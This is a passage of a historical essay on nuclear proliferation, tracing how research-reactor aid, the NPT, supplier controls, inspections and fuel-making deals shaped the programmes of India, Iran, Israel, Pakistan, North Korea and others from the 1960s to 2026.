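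The United States told India in 1970 that it would not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in explosives of any kind. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote in 1971 that an explosion would force Canada to reconsider its nuclear help. US Embassy Canada's *India's Nuclear Intentions* (1972) reported that the chairman of Canada's nuclear regulator, who had just visited India, saw "no chance" of a test under its current leaders. But his own organisation judged that year that India could divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap and processing losses.

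India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* explains that the test surprised Washington partly because policymakers had given India low priority and intelligence reporting on its nuclear program had dwindled over the previous 20 months. Canada suspended its nuclear aid to India four days after the test.

It was harder to show that India had broken its word. Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), an American diplomatic cable sent on the day of the test, noted that India did not accept the American reading of the 1956 promise on heavy water. It added that Indian officials had said only that they were studying peaceful explosions, and that this had not been dishonest. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), India has since conceded that it was testing a weapon design. Even so, when the Bush administration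 wanted a new nuclear deal with India after 2005, the State Department told the Senate that it could not determine whether CIRUS had violated the 1956 contract (Electricity Forum, *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*).

Canada and India disagreed about what "peaceful purposes" meant, and their agreement neither listed forbidden uses nor named anyone to settle the dispute. Under such terms, a supplier cannot prove a breach even after an explosion, which matters for any bargain that lets the supplier cut off access only after a proven breach.

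### Iran: a small reactor and some secret chemistry

The United States agreed in 1960 to give Iran a five-megawatt research reactor, which started up in Tehran in November 1967, five years late. The Americans also supplied about 5.5 kilograms of enriched uranium as fuel, along with hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. Operators can also use hot cells to separate plutonium, although Tehran's could reportedly handle only a few grams. Iran signed the NPT in 1968, and the treaty later gave the IAEA the right to check all of Iran's declared nuclear material.

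In November 2003 the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) described many activities that Iran had hidden from the agency. They included plutonium experiments at two facilities in Tehran between 1988 and 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. Fuhrmann's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that Iran had irradiated the fuel pellets for these experiments in the American reactor. Iran said that it wanted experience in reprocessing chemistry and that it had since dismantled the equipment, according to PBS (2003).

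Iran also hid other work at the research centre that housed the reactor. The IAEA (2003) found that Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them, and was keeping them there in an undeclared laboratory. The Los Angeles Times article *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure* describes experiments with polonium, which has civilian uses but can also help start the chain reaction in a bomb.

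Fuhrmann counts all this as American help for an Iranian weapons programme, which is fair but incomplete. The Tehran reactor produced only a small amount of plutonium, and Iran's route towards bomb material was mainly enrichment, using technology from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan. The Americans gave Iran, then an ally, a place to practise and people who knew how to use it. Twenty years later, Iran was an enemy and still had both.

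### Dimona: aid that was military from the start

Israel received a research reactor under Atoms for Peace, with a $350,000 American grant, but that reactor had no known part in its bomb. The bomb program used a French reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. In 1957, a year after fighting alongside Israel against Egypt over the Suez Canal, France secretly agreed to build the reactor and an underground plant for separating plutonium. Senior French officials knew that Israel wanted the option of a weapon, and some of them wanted Israel to have it. President de Gaulle tried to end France's help with plutonium separation in 1960, but French companies finished the work.

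France knew what it was building at Dimona, so the project wasn't a failure of civilian sharing, but it does show how quickly deliberate help can work. Israel had a bomb by 1967, according to Asterisk. India began earlier, with the better-known reactor, but it had to get its reactor, heavy water and separation plant from different sources, and it didn't test until 1974.

Civilian promises also played a part at Dimona, though a smaller one. Norway supplied the heavy water after Israel pledged to use it peacefully. American scientists visited the site during the 1960s, but they announced their visits in advance, saw only what Israel chose to show them, and never found the separation plant.

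### Reactors that led to no bomb

Of the 26 countries on GAO's list of reactor grants, only Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons today, and neither made its bomb with the American reactor. Pakistan's first bomb material came from Khan's enrichment plant. Austria, Denmark, Greece, Portugal, Thailand and Colombia all took an American reactor, and none later made a serious effort to build weapons.

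Other recipients came closer. Sweden had a research reactor from the United States and was seriously interested in building a bomb, but gave up the idea. So did several industrial countries that could have built one. Asterisk argues that most such states weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. If so, having the technology was seldom enough by itself to lead a country to build a bomb. The count of 26 can't settle whether aid made a bomb more likely, because most countries without aid didn't build one either. Later statistical studies of the question have produced conflicting results.

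The small size of these reactors also helps explain the record. Those in Indonesia, South Korea, South Vietnam and Yugoslavia each produced 100 kilowatts. By the same rule of thumb, a reactor that size would need centuries to make enough plutonium for a bomb. It would probably take even longer, because most American research reactors burned enriched fuel, which yields less plutonium than natural uranium.

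### What mattered most

All four countries in the table received a reactor, but they differed in how much anyone could check and in how they could obtain the plutonium.

| Recipient | Reactor and supplier | Terms | Means of separating plutonium | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | CIRUS, 40 MW, Canada | Promise of peaceful use, minimal safeguards | Plant built by India from American designs | Test in 1974 |
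| Israel | Dimona, France | Secret military deal | Plant built with French help | Bomb by 1967 |
| Iran | Tehran, 5 MW, United States | Peaceful use, later IAEA inspection | Small hot cells | Secret experiments, no bomb |
| Libya | Tajoura, 10 MW, Soviet Union | NPT membership and strict safeguards | Secret laboratory work | Programme abandoned in 2003 |

Separating plutonium from spent fuel made the largest difference. India had spent fuel from CIRUS, its small research reactor at Trombay, in the early 1960s but no weapon-grade plutonium until its reprocessing plant began work in 1964. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued at a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event that help with light-water reactors is less dangerous than what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with making bomb material. India's reactors fit his argument. The plutonium for the 1974 test came from CIRUS,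 and none came from the much larger American light-water station at Tarapur, which was under safeguards.

But this distinction misses some dangerous aid. CIRUS was a civilian research reactor and would not have counted as sensitive aid, yet it was dangerous because it was fairly large, ran on fuel that India could make itself and had almost no inspection. The heavy water that the United States supplied also stayed in the reactor for years, so India did not need regular deliveries that Washington could interrupt.

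The contribution of trained people is the hardest to measure and may be the most durable. India could turn purchased drawings into a working plant because it had engineers and chemists who understood them. Libya had Soviet equipment, oil money and a leader who wanted a bomb, but it had far fewer trained specialists and never made one. Training could also help a government that the supplier would never have given a bomb. Fuhrmann notes that North Korean scientists trained in the Soviet Union, and South African scientists in the United States, in civilian programmes that later helped both countries build weapons.

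Canada's withdrawal in 1974 showed that a supplier could take back little of the aid it had given. Canada stopped work on the second Rajasthan reactor, and India's power programme suffered for years. But CIRUS remained India's main source of weapons plutonium until the larger Dhruva reactor replaced it in the 1980s (Arms Control Wonk, 2005), and it kept running until 2010.

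## Suppliers tighten the terms, 1968–1990

In 1968 the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) replaced the assorted promises of Atoms for Peace with a single set of terms for every member without the bomb. India's nuclear test in 1974 convinced the main suppliers that the treaty left too many gaps. Over the next few years they added conditions to their exports and tried to stop the most dangerous sales. This blocked several routes to a bomb but also gave buyers good reasons to find other suppliers or build their own plants.

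### The treaty bargain

Five articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), make up the bargain. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or "other nuclear explosive devices", which rules out the peaceful explosions India had in mind. Under Article III, they accept IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, known as full-scope safeguards.

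In exchange, under Article IV, they have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members agree to support "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Under Article VI, every member promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The non-nuclear states took on the firmer duties. Those that joined at the start had to begin negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force in 1970, and then had 18 months to complete them, while the disarmament talks have no deadline. The drafters also limited the nuclear-weapon states to those that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any country that built a bomb later could join only by giving it up.

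The treaty left two large gaps. Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, so a member could build either kind of plant under inspection and then, under Article X, leave the treaty on three months' notice. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) reports that American governments have mostly avoided saying whether members have a right to these plants. The other gap concerned countries that refused to join. Suppliers read Article III as requiring safeguards on whatever they sold to such a country, but not on its other facilities. This gave outsiders better terms than members, because an NPT member had to open its whole nuclear industry to inspection, while India could buy a reactor and open only that one.

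Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an extract from the Asterisk article cited earlier, likens the early treaty to a picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Still, membership rose from 46 to 91 states by 1975. Some later members joined under pressure. After India's test, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that had not ratified, and Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified within two years. All three wanted nuclear power and relied on foreign suppliers, so the threat was serious.

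### Why India stayed out

Indian officials set out their objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in private papers in April 1968. *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968) listed the four objections India had already made in public, which were that the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from adding to their own arsenals, had no real link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear work in other countries, and imposed inspection only on states without the bomb.

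Haksar (1968) also raised China as a concern in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a top-secret telegram to the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. Two of the five nuclear powers were not going to sign the treaty, and one of them, China, was a hostile neighbour. Haksar wanted India's delegates neither to overplay nor underplay the Chinese threat, and told them not to mention Pakistan.

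*NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, concludes from the archives that India was pursuing its national interest behind a show of idealism. Haksar's telegram partly supports this. He wrote that India did not need nuclear weapons and should not want them, but that it had as much right to them as anyone. The 1974 test makes it hard to believe that keeping the option open was a minor motive. But the complaint about unequal treatment was also sincere, and many non-aligned governments that did sign the treaty shared it. At the second review conference in 1980, the treaty's members failed to agree on a final statement, largely because of the lack of progress on disarmament.

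The offer of technology seems to have done little to persuade India. In a record of the ENDC, the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty, India's delegate insisted that non-proliferation had nothing to do with a quid pro quo and that nobody wanted compensation. This was an easy position for India to take because it already had CIRUS and a reprocessing plant, and Canada and the United States were building power reactors for it without asking it to join anything. India could do nearly as well without the offer, and accepting would have required it to give up much more.

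### The trigger list and the suppliers' club

The treaty obliged exporters to require safeguards on specialised nuclear equipment but did not define that equipment. Fifteen states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to decide what the rule covered (United Nations, 2000). Their "trigger list" came out in September 1974. According to EDAM, a Turkish research institute, a buyer outside the treaty had to promise not to use a listed item for an explosion, accept IAEA safeguards on it, and demand the same terms from anyone it re-exported the item to.

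Under these rules, Canada could not have sold India a reactor with only a one-sentence promise of peaceful use. But the list covered equipment and materials and left out know-how, including for enrichment and reprocessing. France, a major supplier, had not signed the treaty and did not belong to the committee. Other suppliers feared that if they insisted on safeguards, France would make the sale without requiring any.

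The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger, then US secretary of state, arranged secret talks that would include France. French officials worried about joining what poorer countries would see as a "cartel", but agreed to come after Kissinger promised that the group would decide only by consensus. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan first met in London in April 1975, and the group later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, a White House document, reports general agreement that buyers should renounce any nuclear explosive, whatever they called it.

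By the end of 1975 the seven suppliers had agreed on common guidelines, which *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) describes from British archives. Suppliers would ask for government assurances against explosive use and for guards on nuclear material. They would show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and a buyer of an enrichment plant would need the supplier's permission to enrich above 20 per cent. The conditions also applied to facilities that a buyer derived from the original, which partly addressed the problem India had posed by building a reprocessing plant from American designs.

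The group could not agree on full-scope safeguards. In September 1975 British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour, and two more that would go along if France did. France refused because it would not punish other countries for staying out of a treaty it had not signed itself. The British looked for alternatives, including a scheme to put any plant that handled safeguarded material under safeguards too, so that inspection would spread through a country's nuclear industry. The Americans doubted that it would work. Kissinger had promised that the group would decide by consensus, so France's refusal was enough to keep India's plant-by-plant arrangement available to any other buyer.

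The guidelines had no legal force, but they made it harder to buy a fuel-making plant openly. France said in 1976 that it would license no more exports of reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977. George Vest, an American official, thought the guidelines had closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing the capability on its own.

News of the secret meetings leaked, and according to the History and Public Policy Program at the Wilson Center, the group's then fifteen members agreed to publish the guidelines partly to calm Third World talk of a "secret cartel". By the time the guidelines appeared in February 1978, the group had stopped meeting, and it did not meet again until 1991. France feared that another meeting would anger developing countries, and President Carter's officials had moved on to an international study of whether better technology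 could make the nuclear fuel cycle safe. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had shelved the question of full-scope safeguards. The study concluded in the early 1980s that no technical fix existed.

### The IAEA, the 1978 Act and research-reactor fuel

In 1977 the IAEA decided to stop providing help with enrichment and reprocessing. This ended an awkward arrangement in which the agency that inspected nuclear material also taught people how to separate plutonium. The decision did not affect training by individual governments.

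In the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act* of 1978, Congress required countries without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards if they wanted American reactors or fuel, a condition the suppliers had failed to agree on together. The rule applied to existing customers after a two-year grace period, and Congress told the President to renegotiate older agreements to meet the new standard. The act closed the gap that France had kept open, but only for American sales. It also relied on inspectors who checked only what a government declared, so a secret plant could still go undetected.

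Many research reactors ran on uranium enriched to 90 per cent or more, which a government or a thief could use in a bomb without further enrichment. In 1978 the United States began developing replacement fuels with less than 20 per cent enrichment. Less enriched uranium contains fewer of the atoms that split, so engineers had to pack more uranium into each fuel plate to maintain the reactor's performance. They had to do this for each reactor design, and conversion took decades. It removed bomb material from universities and research institutes, but did not reduce the risk from natural-uranium reactors like CIRUS.

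### Stopping the sale of fuel-making plants

During the same years American officials tried to talk five governments out of buying or building fuel-making plants. They succeeded most clearly in South Korea, which depended on American troops. Its president, Park Chung-hee, had begun a secret weapons programme after Washington told its Asian allies to do more for their own defence and withdrew more than 20,000 soldiers. In 1975 he negotiated with France for a small reprocessing plant. American officials threatened to end civilian nuclear help and, far more seriously, to pull out the remaining troops. Cleary says Park cancelled the purchase that December.

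Park's restraint lasted only while he could count on the American alliance. Hersman and Peters's *Nuclear U-Turns* describes how South Korea restarted its weapons research in 1977, after Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops, and slowed it again when Carter dropped the plan in 1978. Small experiments in enrichment and plutonium separation went on until 1982.

Taiwan also relied on American protection. In 1973 it started up a heavy-water reactor of the type India had used, while its defence ministry secretly worked on plutonium separation. Washington threatened to cut off its fuel and hinted at a freeze on arms sales. Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing facilities and agreed to return American plutonium and to convert the reactor to a fuel mix that included low-enriched uranium, which would cut the reactor's plutonium output. In 1987, eight years after the United States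 had ended its defence treaty with the island, Taiwan began building new fuel-making facilities. American intelligence found them quickly, and Taiwan gave them up in 1988.

American officials proposed a compromise to Iran, a reprocessing plant that several countries would own together. Iranian officials thought the idea ridiculous in the Middle East, where Iran had no close economic ties with its neighbours, and resented it as a form of foreign control. Kissinger defended shared plants in public but privately called the concept a "fraud". He pointed out that a host government could expel its foreign partners, who might not protest if they had other interests to protect.

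The Ford administration then offered to buy back Iran's spent fuel instead, and accepted in principle that Iran could reprocess it if the United States chose not to buy it. Iran turned this down too. After Carter took office with a tougher policy, Iran gave up its plan for a reprocessing plant, and in August 1978 negotiators initialled an agreement that ruled out reprocessing American fuel in Iran. Neither government had signed it when the Shah fell.

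In 1975 West Germany, a close American ally, agreed to sell Brazil between two and eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. It was the first export deal to cover the whole fuel cycle. The CIA later judged that Brazil had chosen West Germany mainly because it would supply an enrichment plant, after the Americans had refused. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) lists helping the nuclear industry and the governing coalition among West Germany's motives. In the State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*, American diplomats report telling the Germans that Brazil was openly hostile to the NPT and wanted to be able to carry out nuclear explosions.

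President Ford and Kissinger did not raise the sale with the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, at any of their three meetings in 1975, because they cared more about other business with him. Carter's government pressed Schmidt in 1977, but he had already committed himself.

The Americans did win stricter inspection terms. The agreement covered West German know-how as well as equipment, so for twenty years the IAEA could inspect any Brazilian plant that used the same process as one the Germans had supplied. The enrichment process they supplied, the jet nozzle, was a poor one that used a great deal of electricity. Brazil had wanted centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium far more cheaply, but WISE, an anti-nuclear group, notes that Urenco, the British-Dutch-German consortium that made them, refused to supply them.

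The jet nozzle never worked well, and Brazil put off the reprocessing plant indefinitely as costs rose. Meanwhile, its armed forces developed centrifuges in a secret parallel programme, which fell outside the inspection terms because it used a different process. Perosa Junior's *A política estadunidense de não proliferação nuclear e o governo Geisel* links the programme's origins to American pressure, which Brazil's generals regarded as interference.

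Pakistan was the hardest case, because its leaders wanted a bomb badly and did not trust American protection. In 1971 it had lost a war to India and, as a result, half its population. In 1976 it agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France, although it had only one power reactor. Ford's officials offered 100 attack aircraft if Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave up the plant, and he refused. Kissinger held back the aircraft but kept other military aid, remarking, "Non-proliferation is not our only objective in South Asia."

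France eventually backed out under American pressure. Stewart says France told Pakistan of its decision in March 1977, while Cleary dates the cancellation to 1978. American intelligence analysts expected the chances of a Pakistani bomb to "sharply diminish" once the sale fell through, but Pakistan had already turned to enrichment.

Cleary concludes from four of these cases that the buyer's wider relationship with Washington mattered most. The record supports this and also suggests that civilian nuclear supply was usually the weaker part of the American offer. South Korea and Taiwan gave way when they stood to lose military protection as well as fuel. Iran is the best evidence that trade alone could win a concession, but the revolution came before anyone could see whether Iran would keep its word. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) is more hopeful about the laws Congress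 passed in these years. It finds that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting them. If that is right, a list of interventions like this one understates what American pressure achieved, because it leaves out the governments that never started a programme.

### The order book closes

Until the 1970s the United States was the only country outside the communist bloc that sold enriched uranium on a large scale. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, with its plants fully booked, stopped taking new long-term orders. It then classified as conditional almost half of the requests it had already received, so those customers could not be sure of getting any fuel. These customers had not broken any promise, and neither had the foreign users whom Washington cut off from Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026.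 A 1975 GAO report listed the loss of American leverage in nuclear affairs abroad among the issues at stake.

In June 1975 President Ford proposed adding enrichment capacity, partly to keep American leadership as a supplier, according to the Energy Research and Development Administration. In 1977 American plants still enriched the fuel for most foreign reactors, but Urenco and the French-led Eurodif were building their own plants, and the Soviet Union was selling to Western utilities. GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* (1984) described a steady decline in the American business.

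The closed order book was only part of the reason. European governments had planned their plants before 1974, and GAO also blamed falling demand and worries about proliferation and safety. But the closure sent customers to Europe just when its plants needed them. The recipient of an American offer now had a lower r, because Washington had shown that it might not deliver, and a higher O, because another supplier would. C was also rising, because American officials were demanding tougher conditions.

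### Tarapur

India's power station at Tarapur was the hardest test of the 1978 Act. When India accepted inspectors there in 1963, the United States agreed to supply the station's enriched fuel for thirty years, and India agreed to buy it only from the United States. Under the Act, the United States could keep supplying the fuel only if India opened all its other nuclear plants, including CIRUS, to inspectors. India replied that it was keeping its side of the contract at Tarapur and that Congress could not rewrite the contract afterwards. Indian officials suggested that if the United States broke the agreement, India would no longer be bound by its own promises about the station.

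The grace period ran out in March 1980. In May, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against licensing two further shipments. Carter, who had signed the Act, overruled it because he wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and feared losing the inspections at Tarapur. The House of Representatives voted heavily to block him, but in September the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let the shipments go ahead.

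Neither government wanted to go through this every year. In 1982 President Reagan and Indira Gandhi settled the dispute by letting France supply the fuel. France required inspections at Tarapur to continue but did not ask for full-scope safeguards. India never opened CIRUS to inspectors, and the United States lost its place as supplier.

Tarapur was a poor place to apply the pressure, although supporters of the Act could fairly say that exports without full-scope safeguards had rewarded India for staying out of the NPT. It was the one large Indian plant whose fuel the United States controlled, and so the one that had accepted American conditions. The real concern was the plants India had built for itself, which needed no American fuel. Other buyers could see that a promise of fuel for thirty years might last only until the next change in American law, even for a customer that had kept its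 side of the deal.

### Buying the parts

Pakistan's enrichment programme got around nearly all these controls. A.Q. Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a Urenco contractor. According to Stewart, Khan passed centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1974 and returned home the following year to run the programme. He already knew which European firms supplied Urenco, and by 1977 Pakistani buyers were ordering parts from them.

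Most of what they ordered was not on the trigger list, which covered equipment designed for nuclear use. Pakistan was buying ordinary industrial goods that also suited a centrifuge plant. Officials called these goods the "grey area". Inverters, which control the speed of electric motors, were typical. They are common in factories, but some run at the very high frequencies that centrifuges need. The suppliers had discussed grey-area goods between 1975 and 1977 but had not agreed on any controls.

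Britain noticed in 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, and guessed their purpose. Because the suppliers' group was no longer meeting, British officials had to write to other governments one by one. They approached five countries they knew made suitable inverters and six more they thought might. They left out the Soviet Union, partly because they feared Moscow would exploit the matter to draw Pakistan closer.

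Some British officials also had doubts about controlling goods with so many legitimate uses. In October 1978 an official in the Department of Trade accepted export controls on inverters as the only practicable way to stop a sale, but repeated his doubts that they would work and his worry that they would harm other trade. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year, while Carter's officials were still concentrating on reprocessing.

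In 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan under a law against helping countries that enriched uranium without safeguards. That December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help against them. Carter offered $400 million a year in aid, which Pakistan turned down as too little. Reagan's government offered more, and Congress made an exception to the law. The aid continued until October 1990, when the White House could no longer confirm that Pakistan did not have a bomb.

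## Stronger inspections and deals to give up fuel-making, 1991–2026

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted full-scope safeguards. During the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site.

The inspectors discovered this only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The ceasefire terms of 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and admit inspectors to sites it had not declared. The inspectors soon found calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with huge magnets. The United States had used calutrons to make the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, so nobody had thought to look for them. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had worried about factories that used an unknown method, and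 Iraq's factories, which used an obsolete one, were nearly as hard to find.

Iraq also tried to make a single bomb from its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel of its French and Soviet research reactors. The Gulf War stopped the work before Iraq had a weapon.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

Under an ordinary NPT safeguards agreement, a government gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. Inspectors check that the list is correct, but at the time they had few ways to check that it was complete. The same weakness appeared in North Korea in 1992, when the agency's samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

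In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a remedy, the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the protocol lets inspectors visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as laboratories, centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. The government must also report its fuel research and relevant imports. If the information is inconsistent, inspectors can ask to see an undeclared site.

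Much of the inspection work now happens before anyone travels. Analysts compare a government's account with satellite pictures, trade records and earlier samples, and look for inconsistencies. Inspectors then visit at short notice and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect dust. A few particles can show how far somebody has enriched uranium in a building, and it is very hard to remove them all.

South Korea provided early evidence that the protocol works. Its protocol came into force in 2004, and that year the government disclosed that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium with lasers in 2000 and had run other experiments it had never reported.

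But the protocol is voluntary, and inspectors still need a government's permission to enter. The Arms Control Association counts 144 states, plus Euratom, that have ratified one. A state planning a secret bomb has a reason to stay out or, like Iran, to stop applying the protocol when relations worsen.

The suppliers also tightened their own rules after Iraq. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met again in 1991 and agreed the next year to control dual-use industrial goods, the "grey area" that Pakistan had exploited. It made full-scope safeguards a condition of reactor and fuel sales. France, which had blocked that condition in 1975, joined the NPT in 1992.

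### North Korea: reactors for a freeze

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, which contained enough plutonium for roughly five bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site. After former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, the two governments negotiated the Agreed Framework and signed it that October.

North Korea promised to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors and eventually dismantle them all. In return, a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would build it two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was running, the United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The negotiators chose light-water reactors because North Korea could not make their fuel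 and would find it harder to use them secretly to make plutonium for bombs.

They also tried to remove the incentive to cheat by carrying out the exchange in stages. North Korea did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until much of the first reactor was built, but it had to do so before the consortium would deliver the key nuclear parts.

The plutonium freeze held for eight years, with IAEA inspectors living near the site, but the rest of the deal ran late. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, and builders did not pour the first reactor's concrete until August 2002. By then North Korea had been buying centrifuge technology from A.Q. Khan's network, although the framework committed it to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment.

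American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment that October, and the consortium stopped its oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January 2003, separated the plutonium from the stored rods and tested a bomb in 2006. Critics of the deal blame its collapse on the cheating, while defenders blame the delays. Both happened, and by 2002 neither side had much reason to trust the other. The freeze kept North Korea from making far more plutonium in the 1990s, but inspectors at Yongbyon had no right to look for centrifuges elsewhere.

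### India: the exception of 2008

India wanted to import uranium and reactors without giving up its nuclear weapons. The suppliers' 1992 rule made that impossible, and by the mid-2000s Indian power stations were running well below capacity for lack of fuel. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia, partly because of China. In 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a deal, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule after several smaller members resisted.

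India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection by 2014, but kept the rest and its weapons plants closed to inspectors. It also reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing and agreed to shut down CIRUS, the reactor that produced the plutonium for its 1974 test, which it did in 2010. The Arms Control Association notes that critics consider India's version of the Additional Protocol weak.

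Inspectors gained access to reactors they had never seen, although India chose which ones. Opponents objected that if India could burn imported uranium in its power stations, it could keep more of its own for bombs. Imports might therefore add to the arsenal even if inspections were perfect and no imported uranium was diverted.

The United States gained some diplomatic support. India voted against Iran at the IAEA in 2005 and 2006, while Congress was considering the deal. Most of the commercial benefit went to others. The Bush administration had predicted reactor sales, but the Arms Control Association reports that no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008. One reason was a 2010 Indian law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Russia was already building reactors at Kudankulam in southern India and went on to build more there.

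The exception also gave other suppliers an argument for making similar sales. China agreed to build two more power reactors for Pakistan, saying that an older contract covered them, and Pakistan asked for an exemption like India's.

### The Emirates: giving up what you do not have

The United Arab Emirates had no reactors in 2008 and wanted several. It offered to renounce enrichment and reprocessing and to apply the Additional Protocol as part of its agreement with Washington. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, signed a first version in January 2009, and the Obama administration negotiated changes and signed a revised version in May. Officials came to call these terms the "gold standard".

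In *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (2025), Nephew and Bowen say the Emirates wanted to show that a country could run a large, modern nuclear power programme without fuel-making plants. The Emirates gave up little at the time by promising not to build them, because they had no enrichment plant to close and no workforce to dismiss. American approval was also valuable, since the four reactors they bought from South Korea contained American technology. All four now run on imported fuel.

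The Emiratis secured the right to ask to renegotiate if Washington gives another country in the Middle East better terms. Even so, they did not take up enrichment after the 2015 deal let Iran keep enriching uranium.

Only Taiwan, which relies heavily on American protection, later accepted the same conditions. Vietnam refused to renounce fuel-making and still got its agreement in 2014. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Washington insisted on a binding renunciation from Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and talks with both stalled. The Obama administration had begun judging each country separately, which seemed discriminatory to the Saudis, who were being asked to give up more than others had.

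### Iran: limits for sanctions relief

By 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, so a promise never to enrich uranium was not achievable. The deal it made that July with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China limited enrichment instead, mainly in exchange for lifting sanctions.

For fifteen years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The enrichment limit was so low, and the size of the stockpile mattered too, because most of the atoms a bomb-maker has to remove are gone long before the uranium is fit for a bomb. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are of the kind that splits easily, and enrichment removes the others. Ignoring losses, those 7 are out of a total of about 190 atoms at 3.67 per cent, 35 at 20 per cent, about 12 at 60 per cent and about 8 at weapons-grade 90 per cent.

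Iran also put about two-thirds of its centrifuges in storage, filled the core of its unfinished heavy-water reactor with concrete and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. American officials calculated that it would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Besides applying the Additional Protocol, inspectors tracked uranium from the mines onwards and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran disputed a request to visit a suspicious site, the deal gave it at most 24 days to let inspectors in or risk the return of sanctions.

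The IAEA repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits. President Trump withdrew from it anyway in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the limits expired too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran waited a year for the Europeans to make up the lost trade. When they could not, Iran began to exceed the limits. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent that year.

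Both sides had kept their concessions reversible. Iran had stored its centrifuges and kept its experts, and the United States had suspended many of its sanctions without repealing them. That made the deal easier to sign and to abandon. The checks worked, but r, the reliability of the promised benefit, turned out to be low.

### Iran since the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the strikes (PBS, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). By the agency's standard, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Since the strikes, inspectors have not known where the uranium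 is or how much of it survives.

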